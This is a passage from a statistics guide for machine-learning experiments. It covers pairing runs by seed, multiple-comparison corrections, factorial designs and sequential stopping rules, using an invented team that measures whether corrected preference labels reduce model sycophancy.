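If later examples move up to fill the gap left by example 7, every batch after the first has different contents. The team can keep the gap by leaving example 7 in the list and multiplying its loss by zero. The batch's total loss should still be divided by two. If the software divides by the number of remaining examples instead, example 1 counts twice as much as it should. Keeping the gap also preserves the number of training steps and therefore the learning-rate schedule.

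The same method works for additions. Both conditions use a list that includes the new examples, and the original condition gives them a weight of zero. Putting a different example in place of a deleted one would also keep the positions aligned, but the experiment would then measure the effect of replacing an example rather than deleting it.

Some training programs save compute by packing several short texts into one long sequence. If the change being tested alters the length of any text, everything packed after that text shifts, so it is best to turn packing off or fix the layout in advance.

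### Measured seed correlations

The highest correlations based on more than a few seeds come from Sharma's tax simulator, in which a government learns a tax policy for 100 households by reinforcement learning, with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions on 22 shared seeds for each of three government objectives. The correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the objective and whether the outcome was economic output or wealth inequality.

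For a government that valued both output and equality, the paired interval for the change in wealth inequality (the Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1) was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few broad tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. In support of this, the typical gap in output between two runs with the same seed was below 15% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality, the gap was 50 to 70% of that variation, and the correlations were lower.

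Most papers do not report a seed correlation, but it can be calculated from the standard deviations of the two conditions and of the paired differences. Rearranging the variance formula gives

ρ = (σ₁² + σ₂² − σ_D²) / (2σ₁σ₂).

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, provide the necessary figures for language models. They compared GRPO with VEPO, a variant that adds a bonus for correct answers the model rarely gives, and trained both with seeds 0, 1 and 2. The score is average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. With 1.5 billion parameters, VEPO gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which have a standard deviation of 0.173. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.46 for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO, so

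ρ = (0.46² + 0.60² − 0.173²) / (2 × 0.46 × 0.60) = 0.98.

With 7 billion parameters, the gains were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, and the standard deviations of the two methods were 0.44 and 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.81.

Both figures are very uncertain. Rounding in the published gains alone means that the larger model's correlation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. More importantly, if the true correlation were zero, three pairs would still produce a correlation of 0.81 or more one time in five, and 0.98 or more about one time in 16. Together, the two results are only weak evidence that the correlation is positive (p ≈ .07). Fu and colleagues warn that three seeds give limited precision.

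In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) used seven seeds and gave both conditions the same starting weights, data order and dropout masks. The experiment tested a step that periodically rescales pairs of weight matrices without changing the model's predictions. In language models of 31 million parameters, this step made almost no difference to ordinary training. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of 0.06 in each condition and 0.024 for the paired differences, which implies a correlation of 0.92 between the conditions. When Kim unbalanced the matrices at the start, rescaling did help, and the implied correlation was 0.82.

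The grid-world agents gave a very different result. Reveron-Fonseca reports standard deviations of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, and a gap of 25.1 points with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5. Half the width of that interval is 4.35 points, so the standard error is 4.35/1.96, or 2.22. Multiplying by √30 for the 30 seeds gives a standard deviation of 12.2 for the paired differences. The correlation is then

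ρ = (8.7² + 8.2² − 12.2²) / (2 × 8.7 × 8.2) ≈ −0.03.

A second estimate, based on the published figure of 43 seeds to detect a 5-point gap, is about 0.05, so pairing by seed had no measurable benefit.

The same seed cannot give an LSTM and a smaller MLP the same starting weights, but that does not seem to fully explain the near-zero correlation between their results. Reveron-Fonseca also compared the LSTM with a copy whose memory was erased at every step. These two networks had the same architecture and shared 20 seeds, and their published intervals again imply a correlation close to zero.

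| Comparison | Pairs | Seed correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax simulator, lowest of six | 22 | 0.68 | 0.36 to 0.86 |
| Tax simulator, highest of six | 22 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Rescaling weights, ordinary start | 7 | 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| Rescaling weights, unbalanced start | 7 | 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.97 |
| GRPO and VEPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 | 0.98 | Too few pairs |
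| GRPO and VEPO, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.81 | Too few pairs |
| LSTM and MLP | 30 | −0.03 | −0.39 to 0.33 |
| LSTM with and without memory | 20 | −0.04 | −0.47 to 0.41 |

The intervals use Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation that needs at least four pairs. All rows except the tax-simulator ones use rounded figures, so their true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

None of these studies changed preference labels, so none provides a correlation the team can use directly. But the correlations tend to be high where the change barely affected the outcome, as with Kim's rescaling, and low where it affected the outcome greatly, as with the LSTM's memory.

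A large change can also make pairing useless by making one condition much noisier than the other. With a different optimiser, the unbalanced start gave Kim's untreated models a standard deviation of 25.2, against 0.09 for the rescaled ones. The implied correlation is about 0.3, but pairing lowered the variance of the difference by only 0.2% because the rescaled models varied too little to cancel much of the variance in the untreated ones.

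### Why matched runs drift apart

Summers and Dinneen's experiments showed that two initially identical runs can diverge after a tiny disturbance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training this divergence happens. They trained an image classifier to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly altered the copy's weights. Then they trained both versions to the end on the same examples in the same order, with no other randomness.

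To compare the final models, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the training loss rose along the way. This rise is called the *loss barrier*. A barrier close to zero means the two runs ended in the same low-loss region, while a high barrier means they ended in different ones.

At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a high barrier. By 0.5% of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

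Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But stability depended on the task, and more pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned BERT on two language-inference tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint produced the highest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics.

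Relabelling disturbs training more persistently than a single nudge. If raters correct one label in ten and each batch holds 64 comparisons, only about one batch in 850 contains no correction. The two runs therefore almost certainly separate at the first step, when training is most sensitive, and are disturbed again at nearly every step after that. In the image experiments, larger batches and a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises) made training more stable, but adopting them just to raise the seed correlation would mean testing a different recipe.

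A high barrier does not prove that the scores are uncorrelated. Kim's models started from random weights, where small disturbances matter most, and their scores still appear to have been correlated. A seed can affect the final score even after the runs diverge, for example if some data orders produce slightly worse models whichever region training ends in. The barrier experiments explain how matching can fail, but finding out whether it did requires scores from paired runs.

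### Sampled text in reinforcement learning

The second stage of the team's training is harder to match than the first because the model generates its own training data. In the first step, both chat models are identical, so they write the same answers if they use the same random numbers. But the two reward models learned from different labels, so they score those answers differently, and the chat models receive different updates.

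Two models with slightly different probabilities can generate different texts even when they share a random seed. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the model's probabilities. Suppose one model chooses "great" for any number below 0.50 and the other for any number below 0.49. If the draw is 0.495, they choose different words. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may differ completely. If the models have a 1% chance of disagreeing at each token, a 200-token answer comes out identical about 13% of the time. Different answers earn different rewards, and training on those rewards pushes the models further apart.

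When all answers draw from one stream of random numbers, a difference in answer length between conditions changes where the next answer starts in the stream. To prevent this, the team can give each answer its own generator, with a seed computed from the run's seed, the training step and the prompt's number. Both conditions should also use the same prompt order. These measures keep the random numbers aligned, but they can't keep the texts the same.

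How much this lowers the correlation is unclear. The grid-world agents also generated their own data, and sharing seeds did not help there. But the tax simulator used reinforcement learning too, and its correlations were the highest. If Sharma's explanation is right, two runs can differ in their details and still have correlated results, as long as something the seed controls determines the broad outcome. Whether this happens with sycophancy is unknown. The team should therefore assume a modest correlation, and its plan should still work if the correlation is zero.

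### One data order for each pair

Sharing a data order within a pair means giving each seed its own order and using it in both conditions. This differs from using one order for all 24 runs, as happened by accident in Li's uncorrected DPO runs.

If every run uses the same data order, the result applies only to that order, just as a result from a single set of corrected labels applies only to that set. Suppose corrected labels reduce sycophancy by 6 points when many of the corrections come late in training, and by 3 points when they come early. Twelve pairs that all use one order would estimate the effect for that order, not the average over orders.

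Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible. They retrained models 200 times for each source and found that data order contributed about as much variance as the initial weights, so there is no good reason to vary one and fix the other. Their advice is compatible with matching, because the team can randomise everything between pairs and keep it the same within each pair.

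The largest source of variation in their tests was the choice of training examples, which they varied by resampling the data. The team could include this source too, by drawing a new random sample of its preference data for each seed and using that sample in both conditions. The result would then also apply to other samples of comparisons from the same raters. Pairing would cancel some of the added variation, but not any differences between samples in the effect of the corrections, and those might require more pairs.

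### Choosing between a paired and an unpaired analysis

With 12 pairs, the team risks little power by using a paired analysis. If the standard deviation is 3 points and the correlation is zero, pairing lowers the power to detect a 4-point effect from 88% to 84%. If the pilot underestimated the standard deviation and it is really 4.4 points, an unpaired test has 56% power, while a paired test has 53% at a correlation of zero and 82% at 0.5. The team therefore replaces Welch's test with a paired t-test on the 12 differences, and replaces the permutation test, used as a check, with the sign-flip test.

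With three or four pairs, the unpaired analysis is usually safer. The break-even correlation is 0.58 with three pairs and 0.41 with four, and a team with so few pairs can't reliably tell whether its runs will be that correlated. The unpaired analysis is also safer when the conditions use different architectures or training programs, so that the same seed controls different things, or when the team can't verify that the runs were matched.

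A team that plans an unpaired analysis should give every run its own seed. Sharing seeds and then ignoring the pairs only makes the test too conservative if paired results are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, the test understates the standard error of the difference between conditions. With a correlation of −0.3 and 12 runs per condition, the false positive rate would be about 8% instead of 5%.

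The team has to choose a test before it sees any results from the corrected labels. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value could raise the false positive rate to as much as 10%. The team also can't wait to see how strongly the pairs are correlated. With 12 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.83, so it would hardly show whether the matching had worked. The pilot can't guide the choice either, because it included only one condition.

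The pilot runs can still save compute if the team sets up the matching before the pilot and saves each run's starting weights and data order. The six pilot runs then become the original-label halves of six pairs, and the team has to train their six corrected-label partners and six new pairs to reach the planned 24 runs.

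## Choosing comparisons and correcting for their number

The team plans a single comparison, between the percentages of sycophantic answers under two sets of labels. Once the models are trained, further comparisons need little or no extra compute. The team could test separately for praise of bad plans and for abandoned answers, score the checkpoints saved during training, or look at business prompts alone. Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive.

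### How false positives accumulate

If a change has no effect, a test at the 0.05 level still detects an effect 5% of the time. Across m independent tests of such changes, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m. This probability is called the *familywise error rate*, and the set of tests it covers is called a family. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives this rate as 14% for three tests and 40% for ten.

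| What a team tests | Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| One change, one score | 1 | 5% |
| Two changes | 2 | 10% |
| Two changes, two scores | 4 | 19% |
| The same at three checkpoints | 12 | 46% |
| The same for four prompt topics | 48 | 91% |

The true rates are somewhat lower, because tests on the same models are correlated. Checkpoints from one run are especially similar, so testing each one makes little sense.

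Picking out the best of several seeds can mislead in a similar way. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with randomly assigned rewards. In one group of 16 runs, accuracy started at 13.5% and the best run reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The best run was relevant to Mao and colleagues because they wanted to know how far such training can take a model, but it would be badly misleading as an estimate of the average effect.

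The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, reported or not. For example, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models. Its results table lists the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but the correction covers all 36 possible pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

### Primary and exploratory outcomes

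The easiest way to limit false positives is to make fewer comparisons. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, sorts outcomes into three groups before a trial begins. Primary outcomes decide whether the trial succeeded. Secondary outcomes can support further claims only after a primary one has succeeded. All other outcomes are exploratory and need no correction because nobody draws firm conclusions from them.

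The team's only primary outcome is the combined percentage it chose during the pilot, scored on the final models over all prompts. Everything else is exploratory. A combined score avoids a correction for multiple comparisons, but the FDA warns that such a score can improve mainly because its least important part does. If corrected labels stopped the model from praising bad plans but it abandoned correct answers as often as before, the percentage would still fall. The team should report both parts with the main result, without presenting either as a separate finding.

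Requiring a significant drop in both behaviours would also need no correction, because there would be only one way to succeed, but it would reduce power. If the two outcomes are independent and each test has 80% power, the chance of detecting both effects is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Reveron-Fonseca fixed the groups in advance for the second part of the grid-world study, and counted a planned comparison in the primary family although its experiment never took place. The LSTM's 3.3-point lead over the network with a clock had a p-value of .021 before correction and .041 after. Without the missing comparison, the p-value would have stayed at .021. Reveron-Fonseca also added a condition after looking at 46 of 80 runs, and labelled its results exploratory.

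### Four corrections applied to the same p-values

Suppose a richer team tests four other remedies for sycophancy. It does 12 runs with each remedy and compares all four with the same 12 runs of the original recipe. Every run has its own seed, and the run-to-run standard deviation is again 3 points. The last four columns give the threshold each p-value has to meet and whether it does.

| Remedy | Drop (points) | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Dunnett | Benjamini-Hochberg |
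|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | 3.7 | .004 | .0125, yes | .0125, yes | .015, yes | .0125, yes |
| Added examples of disagreement | 3.1 | .014 | .0125, no | .0167, yes | .015, yes | .025, yes |
| Shorter reinforcement learning | 2.7 | .030 | .0125, no | .025, no | .015, no | .0375, yes |
| Lower learning rate | 1.3 | .30 | .0125, no | Not tested | .015, no | .05, no |

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances, so four tests at 0.0125 have a familywise error rate of at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

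*Holm's* procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4. If it passes, the procedure compares the next smallest with 0.05/3, then the next with 0.05/2, and so on until one fails. That p-value and all larger ones are treated as not significant. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, even though its later thresholds are more lenient. Suppose three of the four remedies do nothing. When the procedure reaches the first of these three, it can have passed at most one other remedy, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three useless remedies has a p-value below 0.05/3 is at most 5%. The same argument works for any number of useless remedies, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni when testing a set of p-values.

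Software often reports Holm's results as adjusted p-values to compare with 0.05. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3, and so on, and if an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, the software raises it to match. Different p-values can therefore have the same adjusted value. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models' internal representations with brain data, reports a family of 12 tests in which p-values of .016 and .018 both become .145.

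*Dunnett's test* is designed for comparing several treatments with the same control. If the control runs happen to score high, every remedy looks good at once, so the comparisons are correlated. With equal numbers of runs, the correlation between any two is 0.5, because half the variance of each comes from the control average. Four uncorrected comparisons then have a familywise error rate of about 16%, rather than the 19% expected if they were independent. Dunnett's test uses the known correlation to set a slightly more lenient threshold than Bonferroni. It assumes normal scores and equal noise in every condition. A step-down version combines it with Holm's method, but the third remedy would still fail.

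*Benjamini-Hochberg* controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With four tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/4, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/4, and so on. It then declares significant the result with the largest p-value that meets its threshold, along with every result that has a smaller p-value, even if some of those missed their thresholds. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

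### Claims and screening

A team that wants to say "this change reduced sycophancy" should control the familywise error rate, because a single false positive makes the claim wrong. If the team only wants a shortlist for further testing, it can use Benjamini-Hochberg, because testing three remedies further when one is useless wastes some compute but doesn't put a false claim in print.

Statisticians disagree about when to correct for the number of comparisons. Wason, Stecher and Mander (2014), in *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, found that 29 of 59 trials in leading medical journals did so. Some of the statisticians they review see no need to correct when treatments are distinct, since nobody would correct if each treatment had its own trial. Others require correction whenever a trial is meant to settle a question. Statisticians agree more about trials of several doses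 of one treatment, where any success would count in favour of the same product, and Wason and colleagues recommend strict correction for these. For exploratory trials, they warn that strict correction could lead researchers to discard useful treatments, and suggest reporting the familywise error rate instead.

The same distinction applies to retraining. Fixing 25, 50 and 100% of the labels gives the team three chances to support one claim about labels, so those three tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. The case for a correction is weaker if the team is asking separate questions about labels and learning rates, but it is stronger again if the team reports only whichever remedy happened to work.

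### The cost in runs

A stricter threshold requires more runs to reach the same power. In the sample-size formula, only z_α changes, so the number of runs grows by a factor of [(z_α + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84)]². For four comparisons, z_α is 2.50 and the factor is (3.34/2.80)², or 1.42.

| Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold | Extra runs per condition at 80% power | Minimum detectable effect with 12 runs per condition (points) |
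|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .05 | None | 3.6 |
| 2 | .025 | 21% | 4.0 |
| 4 | .0125 | 42% | 4.4 |
| 10 | .005 | 70% | 4.9 |
| 19 | .0026 | 89% | 5.3 |

The last column uses the running example's noise and separate seeds. *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* recommends planning with Bonferroni even if the analysis will use a more powerful method, because some of those methods set their thresholds from data that do not exist yet. A plan made this way tends to include more runs than necessary.

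The number of runs needed per condition rises slowly once there are several comparisons. Going from 10 to 19 comparisons takes 11% more runs per condition, plus the runs for each new condition. These percentages leave out the small-sample correction, which is large when the significance threshold is strict. With five runs per condition, going from one comparison to 19 raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.0 standard deviations to 3.4, an increase of about two-thirds, compared with 37% under the large-sample formula.

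### Twenty versions of DPO

This problem affects the largest comparison in Li's study of fine-tuning methods. Li trained 20 versions of DPO with five seeds each on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and compared 19 of them with the original. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/19, or .0026. Original DPO averaged 49.76% on the school math test. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.89%, but this gain of 4.1 points had p = .013 and did not meet the threshold. The only variant that met it was SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower than the original.

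The paper states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The real power is about 20% without the correction and 2% with it. For 80% power, the corrected test needs an effect of about 3.4 standard deviations, which is larger than ORPO's observed effect of 2.5. The paper also equates 0.8 standard deviations with 1 percentage point, but DPO's standard deviation in this experiment was 2.27 points, so 0.8 standard deviations would be 1.8 points.

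An experiment with the stated power would have needed about 49 seeds per variant, or 980 runs. Li's 100 runs took 30 GPU-hours, so 980 would have taken roughly 290 GPU-hours, a little more than the whole project used.

Li's tests show only that no variant was demonstrably better than original DPO. They don't establish Li's conclusion that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use original DPO. For ORPO, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 7 points without correction, and from about −2 to +10 when widened for 19 comparisons. Neither interval is evidence that the gain is negligible. In Li's later three-seed reruns, every run of another variant, IPO, beat every DPO run, by 3.2 points on average (p ≈ .01, uncorrected). IPO had also been 2.6 points ahead in the larger comparison.

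A different correction would have changed the result only if Li had been screening. Holm's procedure and Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% also select SimPO alone. At a false discovery rate of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg selects four variants: ORPO and DPOP, which did better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO, which did worse. ORPO and DPOP would then be sensible candidates for a second experiment with new seeds. That experiment would also have to rerun DPO with new seeds, since both apparent gains depend on the same five DPO runs.

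All of these calculations assume that the spread between seeds comes from differences in training. That may be wrong, because 12 variants had final losses that did not change with the seed. If their final weights were also identical, the variation in their accuracy came from something other than training. DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 is also three times the 0.75 in the corrected reruns. Li doesn't say which variants were affected, so it is unclear what kind of noise the p-values account for.

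### A relabelling control

The invented team's corrected labels differ from the originals in more than one way. The raters had new instructions not to reward flattery, and they looked at each pair a second time, perhaps more carefully or with more experience. If sycophancy falls, either difference could be the cause.

A third condition can separate the effect of relabelling from the effect of the new instructions. Raters relabel the same pairs under the *old* instructions, and the team trains models on those labels. Suppose 40% of answers are sycophantic with the original labels, 38% after relabelling under the old instructions, and 35% after relabelling under the new ones. Relabelling alone then accounts for 2 points of the drop, and the new instructions account for 3.

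The relabelling control matters most when the team uses the existing labels to choose which pairs to recheck. If it rechecks only pairs in which the flattering answer won, every changed label shifts the data away from flattery, even if the second rater is no more reliable than the first. If a second rater following the same instructions would disagree on 20% of those pairs, rechecking 1,000 of them would remove about 200 labels that favour flattery. The control contains the same shift, so comparing the old and new instructions cancels it out.

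*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used a control of this kind. Some raters learned to judge behaviour by one of two rules, while a control group received training that mentioned no such rule. Their labels matched the rule better than the control group's labels did, and for one of the rules they also led more often to reward functions that produced near-optimal behaviour. Because the control group was trained too, training in general can't explain the difference.

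To make the control comparable, the team should draw both groups of raters from the same pool, assign them to instructions at random and collect both sets of labels in the same period. No rater should label the same pair under both sets of instructions, because memory of the first judgement would influence the second.

Dividing the 24 runs among three conditions would leave eight in each. With separate seeds and a Bonferroni correction for two comparisons, the minimum detectable effect would be about 4.9 points, above the team's target. The team therefore tests in a fixed order, a method the FDA also describes. It first compares models trained on corrected and original labels, using all 12 pairs. It trains 12 more models on the relabelling control only if that difference is significant at 0.05, and then compares them with the corrected-label models, also at 0.05.

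Testing in this order needs no correction. If the corrected labels have no overall effect, the process ends at the first test 95% of the time. If they do have an effect, only the second test can produce a false positive, at a rate of 5%. The team needs 120 GPU-hours beyond the present budget, but only if the first result is positive. Until it runs the second comparison, it can then say that the corrected labels reduced sycophancy, but not that the new instructions did. The second comparison may also have less power, because the instructions may be responsible for only part of the total effect.

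Training the third condition later creates a risk that also arises in *platform trials*, medical trials that add treatments along the way. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2024) explains that comparing a new treatment with control patients recruited earlier can give a biased result if conditions have changed since. For the team, the likely changes are in software and hardware. If the arithmetic is deterministic, the team can check for such changes by retraining one corrected-label model with its old seed and seeing whether the final weights match.

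### Dividing runs between a control and several treatments

When several treatments share a control, the control should get more runs than any one treatment. Let n₀ be the number of control runs, n the number for each of k treatments, and σ the run-to-run standard deviation. Each comparison has a variance of

σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n).

Adding one control run lowers the variance of every comparison by about σ²/n₀². Adding one run to every treatment lowers it by about σ²/n², but takes k runs, so the reduction per run is σ²/(kn²). The best division makes the two equal:

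1/n₀² = 1/(kn²), so n₀ = √k × n.

*Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits the rule to Dunnett. With four remedies and 60 runs, the rule gives the control 20 runs and each remedy 10, which makes the variance of each comparison 10% lower than with 12 runs per condition. The gain is larger with more remedies. Li could have used the same 100 runs to train DPO 24 times and each variant four times, which would have lowered the variance of each comparison by 27% if all versions were equally noisy.

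A noisier control needs even more runs, √k × σ₀/σ times as many, where σ₀ is the control's standard deviation. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, models trained on children's stories matched brain data better than models trained on code by 0.053, with an interval from 0.046 to 0.060. They beat untrained models with random weights by a similar margin, 0.057, but the interval ran from 0.022 to 0.092. None of the comparisons with random weights remained significant after Holm's correction. The test had only 2.3 degrees of freedom, which suggests that a few variable control models caused most of the noise.

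The rule makes comparisons between two treatments less precise, and Bofill Roig and colleagues show that it is generally not optimal when treatments start at different times. When runs are paired by seed, extra control runs have no treatment runs to pair with, so using the same number of runs for control and each treatment is simpler and usually better.

### Factorial designs

A *factorial design* combines several changes so that each run provides information about all of them. Suppose the team also wanted to test a lower learning rate. It could train six models for each of the four combinations of labels and learning rate. It would estimate the effect of labels by comparing the 12 runs with corrected labels to the 12 with original labels, where each group has six runs at each learning rate. It would then regroup the same 24 runs by learning rate to estimate that effect. The team would measure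 each effect as precisely as if it had used all 24 runs to test that change alone.

The label effect is then an average over the two learning rates. If corrected labels help more at one rate than at the other, the difference between the two label effects is called an *interaction*. Its standard error is 2.4 points with separate seeds, twice that of the average label effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. The team wants to know the effect under its existing recipe, so it keeps one learning rate.

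Measuring an interaction requires runs of every combination. Li describes a two-by-two design that crosses model size (3 or 7 billion parameters) with training method (full fine-tuning or LoRA), but the study has no runs of the 7-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but the design cannot show whether that is also true at 7 billion.

With many changes, there are too many combinations to train them all. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a language model with about 51 million active parameters. Each change could be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained a balanced half of them with two seeds each, for a total of 32 runs, so each change was on in 16 runs and off in 16. Testing one change at a time against a common baseline with the same precision would take 16 runs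 of the baseline and 16 of each change, or 96 runs.

The missing combinations make some effects impossible to separate, which statisticians call *aliasing*. If "on" is +1 and "off" is −1, Sengupta's selection contains only combinations in which the five values multiply to +1, so the value of any switch equals the product of the other four. A benefit that depended on the combination of those four would look exactly like an effect of the fifth. Repeating the runs can't separate the two, so the results depend on the assumption that such interactions are small.

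With one seed per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were zero. This gave a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.020 in the model's prediction loss. Adding a second seed let Sengupta estimate the noise from repeated runs, which gave 0.0036. The first estimate was higher because it included variation from many real effects.

With 16 runs on each side, the standard error of an effect is 0.0036 × √(2/16), or 0.0013. The design estimates 15 effects, five for single switches and ten for pairs. Sengupta adjusted for all 15 with the Šidák method, which sets the threshold for each test so that 15 independent tests would have a familywise error rate of exactly 5%. This widened the margin to ±0.0043, from about ±0.0027 for a single test.

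| Change | Average effect on loss (lower is better) | Outside the adjusted margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the network for each token) | −0.0983 | Yes |
| Muon optimiser | −0.0506 | Yes |
| Replacing most attention layers | −0.0365 | Yes |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0194 | Yes |
| Attention gate | +0.0018 | No |

Six of the ten pair effects were also outside the margin. The adjustment changed the result for only one effect, a pair effect of 0.0030 that would have been significant in a single test. Sengupta cautions that runs with the same seed used the same data, so their errors may be related. A shift common to every run with one seed would inflate the noise estimate but cancel out of the effects. Any such shift seems to have been small, because the differences between the two seeds' effects imply a standard deviation of about 0.0038, close to Sengupta's figure.

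The attention gate results show why it can be worth testing changes together. Adding only the gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 with the one seed tested, but the gate had no detectable benefit on average across the selected combinations.

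## Adding runs in stages

The team's plan fixes the number of runs before training starts. The team could instead train half of them, look at the result, and then decide whether to train the rest. This can save compute, but it produces extra false positives unless the team sets rules for the decision in advance.

### Training a few more seeds

Training more pairs and testing again only when the first result is not significant pushes the false positive rate above 5%. Suppose the team gets p = .07 from its 12 pairs and adds a few more. It would have stopped at p = .04, so the extra runs can turn a non-significant result into a significant one but never the reverse. The false positive rate depends on what the team would have done after other results, so it is also too high for a team that gets p = .03 from its first 12 pairs but would have trained more after p = .07.

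The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives a false positive rate of 14.2% for five uncorrected looks at the data and 37.4% for 100.

| Looks | False positive rate if every look uses .05 | Constant threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | .050 |
| 2 | 8.3% | .029 |
| 3 | 10.7% | .022 |
| 4 | 12.6% | .018 |
| 5 | 14.2% | .016 |

These figures assume equally spaced looks and a known standard deviation. They are lower than the rates for independent tests because each look reuses the earlier runs. Adding runs only after a near miss raises the false positive rate less. If a team doubled its runs only when p fell between .05 and .10, the rate would be 5.8%. But a team that hasn't written down such a rule can't know what it would have counted as a near miss, or how many times it would have added runs.

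### Planning the looks

A *group-sequential design* lets a team stop early while keeping the overall false positive rate at 5%. Before starting, the team decides how many times to check the results and after how many runs. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, set a similar schedule in advance, with eight seeds for one comparison and the option to extend it to eleven. If the decision to extend depends on the result, the significance threshold also has to change.

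The next step is to divide the 5% among the looks. The *Pocock* method uses the same threshold every time, as in the table above. The *O'Brien-Fleming* method is very strict at first and leaves most of the 5% for the end. *Increasing efficiency of preclinical research by group sequential designs* (Neumann, Grittner and colleagues, 2017) gives its thresholds for three looks as .0006, .0151 and .0471. Experiments with a large early effect stop early more often under Pocock, while O'Brien-Fleming loses almost no power at the final look. The Peto method is simpler, and *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes it as p < .001 at every early look and p < .05 at the last.

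If a cluster failure leaves the team with five pairs instead of six at the first look, the team can recalculate the thresholds with an *alpha-spending function*. This function sets how much of the 5% false-positive rate the team may use by the time it has completed a given share of the runs. The new thresholds are valid only if the results don't influence when the team looks.

The team can also plan to stop for *futility*, when the experiment is unlikely to succeed. One guide is *conditional power*, the chance of a significant final result given the runs so far. Suppose the first six of 12 planned pairs show an average drop of 1 point. With a Pocock threshold and a known standard deviation, conditional power is about 42% if the true effect is 4 points, but 3% if it is the observed 1 point. The first figure may be too optimistic, and the second relies on a very uncertain estimate. A simpler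 rule is to stop if the first half shows no drop.

If the rule is *binding*, the team must stop when its condition is met. This prevents some false positives, so the significance thresholds can be slightly more lenient. In *Randomization in clinical trials with small sample sizes using group sequential designs*, Bodden, Hilgers and König (2025) studied trials with three looks and 24 patients, the same number as the team's runs. For an effect of one standard deviation, stopping whenever the trend pointed the wrong way reduced power from 68.2% to 67.1% with a binding rule and to 66.4% with a non-binding one.

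Teams that want to check their results after every run can use *anytime-valid* tests. *AdapBench* (2026) uses one to decide how long to run software benchmarks. The method is like betting against the hypothesis of no effect. If that hypothesis is true, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. Such tests generally need more data than a design with two planned looks, so they suit measurements that take little compute better than training runs.

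### Six pairs, then up to twelve

A natural time for the first look is after the team trains the six corrected-label partners of the pilot runs, which completes six pairs and brings the total to 120 GPU-hours. Six more pairs would take another 120, so the average total is 120 GPU-hours plus 120 times the probability of continuing.

The following results assume a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points and a seed correlation of zero. The numbers in brackets are the paired t-test thresholds, in standard errors.

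| Plan | First look | Second look | Power for 4 points | Average GPU-hours, no effect | Average GPU-hours, 4-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 12 pairs | None | .05 (2.2) | 84% | 240 | 240 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | .0031 (5.4) | .049 (2.2) | 84% | 240 | 232 |
| Pocock | .0294 (3.0) | .0294 (2.5) | 79% | 236 | 199 |
| Pocock, also stopping if there is no drop | .0294 (3.0) | .0294 (2.5) | 79% | 178 | 197 |

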